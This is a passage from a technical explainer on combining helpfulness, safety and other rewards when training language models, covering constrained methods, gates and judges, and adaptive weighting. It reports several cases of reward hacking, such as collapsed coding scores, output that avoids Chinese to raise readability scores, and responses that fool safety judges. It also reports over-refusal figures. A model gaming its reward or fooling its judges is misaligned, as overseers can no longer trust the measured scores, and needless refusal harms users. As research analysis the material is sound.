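This loss of helpfulness is odd, since a penalty that disappears at the limit shouldn't do more harm when it is larger. A possible explanation is that the paper's settings list the limit as −0.4 or −0.5, but the cost model outputs a probability between 0 and 1. The average cost would then always be above the limit and the penalty would never switch off, making the method an ordinary weighted sum with a large weight on cost. The minus signs may be a misprint, because the plots for this test put the limit at 0.5. Until that is clear,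 the results are weak evidence that a penalty on violations works better than a well-chosen fixed weight.

### One reward at a time

The exponential formula also lets a developer train on the rewards in sequence. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), reweighting responses for helpfulness and then for safety gives the same policy as doing both at once. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called SACPO. It first trains the policy for helpfulness with KL coefficient β, then uses the result as the new starting model and trains it for safety with coefficient β/λ.

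In the earlier example with answers and refusals, training for helpfulness lowers the odds of a refusal from 1 to 0.135. Training for safety with λ = 1.55 then multiplies the odds by about 22, which brings them to 3, as before. In theory, the order of the two steps makes no difference. They can use different prompts and different algorithms, so a developer could train on comparisons for helpfulness and on good-or-bad labels for safety.

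SACPO avoids oscillation because it has no multiplier updates, but the developer still has to choose λ. Wachi and colleagues offer a way to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness afterwards that takes less computation, by merging the parameters of trained models. They report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. Pandit and colleagues later compared SACPO with CS-RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Human judges preferred CS-RLHF for helpfulness by 695 to 461, and for harmlessness by a narrower 554 to 509.

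### Applying the multiplier without training

LARA, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It estimates the multiplier from a small set of prompts, using the same kind of function as Huang and colleagues. The average cost never increases as the multiplier rises, so a binary search finds the right value. LARA then generates several responses to each user's prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where c is the cost.

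For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit on test prompts, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. According to separate reward and cost models, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that requires training, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA also needs extra compute for every reply because it must generate several samples.

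The results were less clear when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, because its ratings hardly differed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. But the multiplier may also have changed those models' scores more than it changed the responses.

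The team also used the combined score to guide each token choice. The multiplier is only a heuristic for individual tokens, because exact guidance would require averaging over every possible continuation. All three token-level methods scored below the original model on the helpfulness reward.

### Failures that a better solver leaves in place

Better solvers can reduce oscillation and the number of training runs needed to find a weight. Some can also show before training that a threshold is impossible to meet. In the example with answers and refusals, no policy can improve the average safety score by more than 1. If a developer requires an improvement of 1.2, D(λ) keeps falling as λ grows and never reaches a minimum.

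If the threshold is attainable but wrong, a better solver only holds the policy at the wrong level more reliably. It also doesn't help when an "at least" constraint lets a correlated component rise past its proxy point, or when an average lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, because both are part of the correct solution to the problem as stated. Fixing these problems requires different constraints.

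A gamed component is harder to detect because the solver uses only the score. Huang and colleagues' accurate predictions, for example, are of scores from the same safety model they used in training. If a policy learns to exploit errors in the cost model, the measured cost falls, and a multiplier that is updated during training falls with it. Training then puts more weight on helpfulness while the responses may be becoming more harmful.

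## When do gates, piecewise rules and judges replace a sum?

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score of a policy's responses, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one. A developer can prevent this by applying a rule to each response separately, such as giving zero reward to any response that fails a safety check, however helpful it is. Such a rule is a fixed function of the component scores, so PPO or GRPO can train on the result as usual, with no Lagrange multiplier to update.

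The rule still doesn't guarantee that every response will pass. Suppose half of the starting model's responses fail a check, and passing earns a reward of 1 while failing earns 0. With a KL coefficient of β, the best policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, about 12% of responses still fail. If β is 0.1, fewer than one in 20,000 do. The failure rate therefore depends on the size of the reward and the KL coefficient, whereas a constraint on the average lets the developer choose the rate directly.

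### Switching between two scores

Meta used a piecewise rule to train Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight chat model from July 2023. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), the team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. Each model's score lies between 0 and 1. The team also tagged prompts that might draw unsafe responses. The reward is

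R(x, y) = safety score, if the prompt has a tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R(x, y) = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses with a safety score below 0.15 were unsafe, but this cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags add protection because the safety score applies on tagged prompts even when it is above the cut-off.

The team then rescaled the result to make training more stable and to balance it against the KL penalty. They applied the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1, and then whitened the scores. For a single score, whitening means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Here are two invented responses to an untagged prompt, in a batch whose logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

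| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the two scores | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2's rule | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After the logit | 0.41 | −2.20 |
| After whitening | 0.27 | −1.46 |

The sum favours B, while Llama 2's rule clearly favours A.

The rule's main drawback is that the reward jumps at the cut-off, so small errors in the safety model can change it a lot. If a response has a helpfulness score of 0.90 and its safety score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, the reward's logit falls from 2.20 to −1.82. If the helpfulness score is instead 0.05, the same fall in safety wrongly raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.14. Using the lower of the two scores would avoid both problems, but safety would then affect the reward on many ordinary prompts where Meta wanted only helpfulness to count.

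Helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on tagged prompts, so a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer earn the same reward if they are equally safe. The rule therefore does nothing to discourage over-refusal on those prompts. Meta's evaluations compared complete models, each with new preference data and new reward models, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule.

### Letting judges filter the responses

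Reward models are poorly suited to some checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A later Meta team, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, therefore added a "mixture of judges", each of which passes or fails a response. There are two kinds:

- Rule-based judges are programs. One compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, one runs code against unit tests, and one checks more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, such as answering in two paragraphs.
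- Model-based judges are language models. One detects refusals of harmless requests, one compares factual claims with verified information, and one, LlamaGuard2, detects unsafe content.

Constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO) requires a response to pass every judge that applies to its task, and maximizes the reward among the responses that pass. It uses no multipliers.

CGPO also replaces the raw reward with a calibrated one:

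R_cal(x, y) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ) )

Here ȳ is a baseline response to the same prompt, taken from existing training data or generated by the starting model. The calibrated reward estimates the probability that a person would prefer y to ȳ. Subtracting the baseline's score cancels the arbitrary offsets between prompts, and keeping the result between 0 and 1 prevents a single extreme score from dominating an update.

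Three methods train on the filtered responses. CRPG is a policy-gradient method, CODPO is based on DPO, and CRRAFT fine-tunes the policy on its own best responses.

| Method | Passing responses | Failing responses | If every response to a prompt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPG | Earn the calibrated reward | Earn 0 | All earn 0 |
| CODPO | The one with the highest reward becomes the preferred response | The one with the lowest reward becomes the rejected response | Skips the prompt |
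| CRRAFT | Trains on the one with the highest reward, weighted by its calibrated reward | Ignores them | Trains on the baseline response if that passes, and otherwise skips the prompt |

CRPG subtracts the batch average from each reward. If four responses earn 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.45, 0.25, −0.35 and −0.35. The policy therefore learns to avoid failures as well as repeat successes, but a near miss gets the same advantage as a complete failure. CRPG also shrinks the reward as a response becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, until the reward reaches zero at a set limit. CRRAFT discards responses beyond such a limit.

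Each of five tasks had its own prompts, reward model, judges and settings. The task for harmful requests, for example, used a safety reward model and LlamaGuard2, while mathematics and coding used the helpfulness reward model with the answer and unit-test judges. Tasks with precise judges also had a looser KL limit and more responses per prompt, because they benefit from more exploration. The method then adds the gradients from the five tasks using fixed weights. It therefore still uses a weighted sum, but of updates from different prompts instead of scores for the same response, and those updates can still conflict.

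The experiments started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The PPO baseline used a single reward model, trained on all the preference data, and no judges. The team tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, both with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| Measure | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 16.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
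| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

CRPG and CRRAFT did better than PPO and DPO on most measures, but no method was best on both safety and refusals. CRPG refused harmless requests least often and gave unsafe responses most often, while CODPO did the opposite.

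PPO's coding score collapsed during training when the prompt contained no examples. The same happened on MBPP, a second set of programming problems, where PPO solved 0.2% without examples and 62% with four. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking. The policy could evidently still program, so it may have learned a style of answer that the reward model scored highly but that didn't work as code.

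A second test supports the view that the judges prevented this. When the team removed all the judges from CRPG and changed nothing else, zero-shot coding scores fell sharply after about 180 of the 600 training steps, much as they had under PPO. Mathematics scores improved less than they had with judges.

However, removing the judges also removed all information about correct answers and test results, which the PPO baseline lacked too. The experiments therefore show that this information helps, but not that filtering responses works better than adding the judges' verdicts to a weighted sum.

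### Fitting a sum to a ranking

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are still combined in a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the sum ranks responses as a set of rules would. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written policy that assigns each request one of three kinds of response: comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy, for example when a user talks about self-harm.

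The team broke these descriptions into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method also combines these probabilities into five broader classes, ranging from an ideal response to one with disallowed content. Each probability is a feature φᵢ, and the total reward is

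R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where r is an ordinary helpfulness reward. To choose the weights, the team generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and minimized

loss = max( 0, 1 + R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁) )

where the rules rank y₁ above y₂. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1. The rule-based part then has to score the refusal 3 points higher than the instructions for the refusal's total to lead by 1. Fitting the rule-based part takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

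Since the total is still a sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a violation. If training produces harmful instructions that score 5 for helpfulness, their total exceeds the refusal's by one point. A gate would still reject them, provided the grader recognized them as harmful.

The team compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with adding safety comparisons labelled by people. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

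| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rule-based rewards produced far less over-refusal than training on human data, but somewhat more disallowed content. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found disallowed content in 4.0% of responses with rule-based rewards, 0.2% with human data and 30.7% with helpfulness training alone.

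The first version of the human-data baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the reward model had been trained on too few examples in which a refusal ranked low. The team added more such examples before making the comparison. A better-balanced dataset might have narrowed the gap further.

In a further test, a smaller model refused about 12% of harmless requests with hand-set weights, compared with 6% with fitted weights, but it also gave fewer unsafe responses. The hand-set weights ranged from −1 for disallowed content to 1 for an ideal response, and were then multiplied by ten. In another test, the team dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts, much as Llama 2's rule does on tagged prompts, and over-refusal rose slightly.

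OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the method as already in use, and The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports OpenAI's statement that the method has been part of the company's safety system since GPT-4 launched.

### A soft "and"

Another way to stop a high score on one component from making up for a low score on another is to transform each score before adding. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

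u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x) )

where rᵢ,ref(x) is the score of a reference response that is good enough on quality i. As with the calibrated reward in CGPO, σ gives the probability that a person would prefer y to the reference. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for a given response, the product of these probabilities is the chance that the response is good in every respect. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

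For example, suppose one response has a probability of 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Both get the same score from an ordinary sum, because their raw rewards, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed reward raises the odds of the balanced response over the lopsided one by a factor of 1.8.

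Gains also shrink once a component is good enough. The slope of each term is 1 − σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref), which is 0.95 when the score is three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three points above it. It acts as a weight that varies by response and is largest where the response is weakest. The reward has no jumps, and very poor responses still earn more reward by improving, whereas the calibrated reward without the logarithm is nearly flat for both very poor and very good responses.

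The shrinking gain at high rewards also limits overoptimization. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1% more likely under the transformed reward. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For the weighted sum, they tried nine weights and reported the best. They used a larger reward model, kept out of training, to measure how often a response beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed reward did better whether the policy stayed close to the starting model or moved further away. The gap was very large when the policy moved further away, because the policy trained on the sum had begun to overoptimize.

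Unlike the CGPO experiments, this comparison gave both methods the same information, so it is better evidence that the way of combining scores matters. The evaluation may have favored the transformed reward, because it counted success on both qualities at once, which is what that reward aims for, and because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the smaller ones and may have shared some of their flaws.

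The method requires choosing a reference value for each reward instead of a weight. In the PPO experiments, the team used the starting model's median score for harmlessness and its 75th percentile score for helpfulness. They chose a higher percentile for helpfulness because the best weighted sum had given it 60% of the weight.

A reference that is too low makes the transformed reward level off before the policy has improved much, while one that is too high leaves it almost linear, so it behaves like an ordinary sum. In a test with helpfulness alone, a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward, partly because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset. The assumption of independent judgements can also fail. If two components measure the same thing and each gives a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25, so the shared quality counts twice.

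### When nearly every response fails

A strict gate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If a response passes with probability p, the chance that all G responses to a prompt fail is (1 − p)^G. With a pass rate of 1%, this is 92% for groups of 8 and 53% for groups of 64. If failing responses all earn zero, every GRPO advantage is 0. CRPG can still push failing responses down, because it compares them with the whole batch, but the policy has no good response to that prompt to reinforce.

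Adding gates makes this worse. If a policy passes each of five independent checks half the time, it passes all five only 3% of the time. A sum would still reward a response that passes four checks more than one that passes two.

If only one response in a group of 64 passes, GRPO gives it a very large advantage of about 7.9, even if the judge passed it by mistake. According to Liu and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce this advantage to 0.98.

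A gate can also remove a reward on the problems where it would help most. *ReCode* (2025) trains models to write code using a reward for the quality of their reasoning, but counts that reward only when the program runs successfully. Without the gate, the policy could raise its reasoning score without writing more correct programs. But the gate also means that the reasoning reward gives no help on problems the policy can't yet solve. The conditioned rewards in GDPO and the trust-anchored gating of Li, Woo and colleagues, both covered in later sections, use similar gates.

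Partial credit avoids some of these difficulties. Mu and colleagues, for example, rank a clumsy refusal between an ideal one and disallowed content, so a policy can improve in stages. A judge's verdict can also be one term in an average. On harmless prompts, Kim and Kumar average a reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the response is a refusal. Strict gates are better when the starting policy already passes fairly often and no other quality could make up for a failure.

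### Judges that make mistakes

With a gate, a response that wrongly passes receives its full reward. Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses are harmful, and a judge catches 55% of them, as Llama 2's cut-off did. Suppose also that the harmful responses score two points higher on helpfulness and that the KL coefficient is 1. Even if training eliminates every harmful response that the judge can catch, the ones it misses grow from 4.5% of responses to 27%, more than the original 10% total. Without the gate, harmful responses would reach 45%.

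Training can also produce new responses that fool the judge. *Reliable to Expressive* (2026), a study of how to train safety judges, cites earlier findings that small style changes can shift the share of harmful responses a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. Some adversarial responses led certain judges to label all harmful content safe.

Larger judges usually make fewer mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, the grader's average accuracy on individual propositions rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, and policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. Style has less influence on programs that compare an answer with a known solution, so gates are easier to trust for mathematics than for harmlessness. Xu and colleagues added LlamaGuard2 because their safety reward model was not accurate enough by itself, but the share of unsafe responses to adversarial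 prompts still rose from 3% before CRPG training to 5% after it.

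## How do adaptive weights work when no thresholds are set?

Adaptive weighting usually doesn't need a threshold set in advance, whereas gates need one such as a pass mark and constraints need one such as a limit on average cost. The developer chooses which rewards to include, and a rule adjusts their weights during training based on how much the rewards vary, how their gradients interact or how far they have progressed.

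Adaptive weights differ from constraints when a reward gets high. Under a constraint, training eases off once the reward passes its threshold, or even pushes it back down. Adaptive weights stay positive, so training always pushes each reward upward, and the weights only change how hard it pushes on each one relative to the others.

### What GRPO loses by standardizing a sum

Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO loses information when it standardizes a summed reward within each group. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). They are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better response now satisfies both criteria instead of one. In larger groups, standardizing preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between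 totals but still discards their absolute sizes.

Liu and colleagues tried a simple fix, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This gives advantages of ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second, but the policy never learned the required format.

### Standardizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO standardize each reward within the group before adding. With optional weights wₖ, the advantage of response i is

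Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · ( rᵢₖ − meanₖ ) / stdₖ

In the example, responses with totals of 0 and 1 differ on only one reward, so their advantages are ±0.71. Responses with totals of 0 and 2 differ on both rewards, so their advantages are ±1.41.

MO-GRPO stops there. GDPO standardizes the result again, this time over the whole batch:

Âᵢ = ( Aᵢ − batch mean ) / batch std

This rescaling keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. (The sum of four uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of 2.) It multiplies the advantages for all prompts by the same amount, so the second case still gets twice the advantage of the first. Without this step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

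Standardizing each reward separately doesn't recover every difference between responses that is lost when the rewards are summed first. Suppose three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the second reward is one minus the first and the two standardized rewards cancel. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case that GDPO handles better.

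Dividing by the standard deviation is itself a form of adaptive weighting. If 15 of 16 responses meet a length limit, the one that fails gets an advantage of −3.9 from that reward. A reward that the policy almost always earns therefore produces rare but large penalties, and it contributes nothing when every response in the group earns it.

Two further tests by Ichihara and colleagues suggest that adapting the weights during training may add little benefit. In the first, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation before training and kept them fixed. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO and also avoided reward hacking. A fixed rescaling is equivalent to a fixed weight, so the main benefit seems to come from putting the rewards on comparable scales. However, the team warns that such estimates can make learning unstable when the data change.

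The second test was English-to-Chinese translation, where Llama could raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. Training with GRPO raised the share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%, while training with MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The team then added a penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward, which closed most of the gap between the two methods. GRPO's translations now beat the starting model's in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2%, and MO-GRPO's did so in 74.0%, up from 71.7%.

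### How well does GDPO work?

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model size | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
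| 1.5 billion | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They then trained three reasoning models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, GDPO was 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate than GRPO and broke the length limit less often. But all three models were still 0.4 to 6.8 points less accurate on AIME than before training. On easier tests, both methods often improved accuracy. In a coding experiment with three rewards, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

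Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got far worse results from GDPO in *DVAO*, where they trained two Qwen3 base models with similar rewards for accuracy and length. GDPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 25.8% to 13.4%, while GRPO on a weighted sum of the rewards raised it to 39.0%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GDPO lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 14.7%, and the weighted sum raised it to 46.3%. Nearly all of the GDPO models' answers met the length limit, but most were wrong.

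Standardizing each reward separately but skipping the batch step gave 38.8% and 45.4%, so the batch step may be the cause. Once the responses within most groups score the same on a reward, the batch standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain.

### When lowering a weight has little effect

The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In Liu and colleagues' runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell and only later recovered. The team tried to prioritize correctness in the 7-billion-parameter version by lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

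Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. The conditioned length reward is

r̃_length = 1 if the response is within the limit and correct, and 0 otherwise

A short wrong answer now earns no more reward than a long wrong one, so the policy can't increase its reward by sacrificing correctness for brevity. Here are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Length reward | Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
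|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the conditioned reward was the only combination that beat the starting model on both measures. Lowering the length weight also began to have the expected effect of making overlong answers steadily more common. The condition is a gate like those in the previous section, so the developer must specify which reward comes first. Standardizing each reward separately does not replace that decision, because Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO can also collapse when an auxiliary reward is easy.

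### Weights that follow gradients

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to adjust the reward during training, either by changing the weights or by rescaling the whole reward. They argue that fixed weights can't reach the best trade-offs where the Pareto frontier bends inward. The frontier for an unrestricted policy never bends inward, so their argument depends on the network being unable to represent every policy.

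Their gradient-based method computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each reward and measures its influence:

Iᵢ = gᵢ · Σₖ gₖ

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp( η Iᵢ / µ ), then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1

Here η is a step size and µ limits how fast the weights move. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. For example, suppose two rewards have gradients (2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum is (1.5, 0.5), so the influences are 3 and −0.5. With η/µ = 0.1, weights that start equal become 59% and 41%. The second reward loses weight because it conflicts with the first, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would raise its weight if that reward were below its threshold.

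The team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the method with three sets of fixed weights. The figures for GRPO are averages over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto frontier.

| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, half on accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
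| Fixed, mostly on conciseness and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based policy was as accurate as the best fixed weights, with responses more than a fifth shorter. But the paper also reports fixed-weight runs with other training settings, including a different learning-rate schedule and normal clipping. In those runs, the weights that favoured conciseness and clarity gave 83.7% accuracy, a response length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. Ordinary training settings therefore seem to matter about as much as adaptive weights.

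Across three algorithms, the gradient-based method took an average of 6.1 fewer steps, out of about 70, to reach its Pareto frontier. This is unlikely to save time, because every step requires extra gradient computations. With some other models, shortening responses always reduced accuracy, and the team's methods helped little.

Their second method leaves the weights alone and multiplies the whole reward by

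m = 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh( ΔHV )

where ΔHV is the gain in hypervolume, the size of the region of results that the checkpoints so far match or beat. With two measures, suppose the only earlier checkpoint scored 0.6 and 0.5, which covers an area of 0.30. A new one that scores 0.5 and 0.7 adds 0.10, so m is 0.65. If a checkpoint adds nothing, m is 0.5.

With GRPO, the multiplier m should have no effect, because it is the same for every response in a group and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Yet the GRPO runs with and without the multiplier had different results, such as accuracies of 85.0% and 83.2% when half the weight was on accuracy. Unless the implementation leaves out the division, these differences are only variation between runs. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the multiplier acts more like a changing learning rate. It improved all three measures for two of the three sets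 of weights, but lowered accuracy and clarity for the third.

### Weights that follow variation

Computing a gradient for each reward is expensive, so other methods use only the rewards' own statistics. DVAO, from Jiang and colleagues, weights each standardized reward by its standard deviation within the group, σₖ. If r is the weighted sum of the rewards, the advantage is

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ σₖ Aᵢₖ / Σₖ wₖ σₖ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / Σₖ wₖ σₖ

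where Aᵢₖ is the standardized reward. Multiplying by σₖ undoes the standardization, so within each prompt the balance between rewards is the same as in ordinary GRPO with fixed weights. Only the size of the update differs, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total instead. For two weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3, DVAO's update is 90% as large as GRPO's if their correlation is 0.5, and 66% as large if it is −0.5. DVAO therefore takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards conflict.

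Those smaller steps may still help. DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy with the 4-billion-parameter model and 47.5% with the larger one, compared with 39.0% and 46.3% for GRPO on the weighted sum. More of DVAO's answers also met the length limit.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAW* that rewards level off at different times. In their tool-calling runs, correctness stopped improving after 25 to 30 steps, while format was only beginning to improve. Standardizing each reward separately can then do harm, because it magnifies small random differences in the reward that has levelled off. In one of their examples, differences of 0.05 become advantages of ±1.41.

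SAW instead weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean over the whole batch:

CVₖ = σₖ / µₖ

wₖ = CVₖ / Σⱼ CVⱼ

If a share p of responses earns a pass-or-fail reward, the reward's coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). This is 0.23 for a reward that 95% of responses earn and 4.36 for one that 5% earn, so the rarer reward gets 95% of the weight. The two rewards have the same standard deviation, so a rule based on standard deviation alone would weight them equally.

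The method needs positive averages, so it first subtracts the lowest possible score from each reward. The weights therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of lowest score. A reward between −3 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a coefficient of variation of 0.10. If the lowest possible score were −10, the coefficient would be 0.04, even if no response ever received that score.

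He et al. added SAW and gradient-based weighting to GRPO and GDPO. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on tool calling, and the smaller one on summarizing Reddit posts as well.

| Training | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Tool calling, 3 billion | Summaries (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
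| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

SAW had the best score in every comparison, but its gains in tool calling were at most about one percentage point. Each figure averages four evaluations of the same model, so the figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. SAW has a clearer advantage in speed. It added less than 3% to the time per step, while gradient-based weighting added 159% to 189%.

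### Weights that follow progress

AdaReward, from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, raises the weight of a reward that lags behind a target. The team trained Qwen3-14B to judge pairs of answers by writing out a discussion among several imagined judges. Four rewards covered the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether discussing had helped, and format. Every five steps, the method compares each reward's average R̄ₖ with its target ρₖ:

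gap: δₖ = ρₖ − R̄ₖ

proposed weight: w̃ₖ = wₖ · ( 1 + α δₖ ), with α = 0.5 below the target and 0.1 above it

new weight: 0.3 wₖ + 0.7 w̃ₖ

The proposed weight must stay between 3 and 10 for the verdict reward and between 1 and 4 for the other rewards. Suppose the verdict reward has a weight of 5, an average of 0.75 and a target of 0.95. Its weight rises to 5.35, and if the gap persists, it gets close to the cap of 10 after about ten updates.

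Weights fall much more slowly than they rise. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and can't exceed 1, so its weight falls by at most 0.07% per update. In practice, the balance shifts mainly because the weights of lagging rewards rise.

AdaReward is closer to a constrained method than the others are because it sets targets. Its update resembles the one in Safe RLHF, which also multiplies the current weight by a factor that depends on the gap. Unlike Safe RLHF, AdaReward has a minimum weight, which keeps pushing a reward up after it has reached its target. The targets range from 0.85 to 0.99, so they are goals for good performance rather than estimates of where a reward stops being useful.

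The trained judges took two tests that check verdicts against known preferences.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed weights, GRPO | Fixed weights, GDPO | Adaptive weights, GRPO | Adaptive weights, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.53% | 87.45% | 89.74% | 89.98% | 91.33% |
| RM-Bench | 83.77% | 83.98% | 84.98% | 85.64% | 87.54% |

Adaptive weights added between 1.6 and 2.6 points, while reinforcement learning with fixed weights barely helped. The table has only one fixed-weight result per algorithm, so better fixed weights might have narrowed the gap. Removing the format reward lowered the scores by about two points, even though the policy mastered the format within about 50 steps. A reward can still be useful after it levels off, which is a reason to keep a minimum weight.

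### A misleading reward can keep its weight

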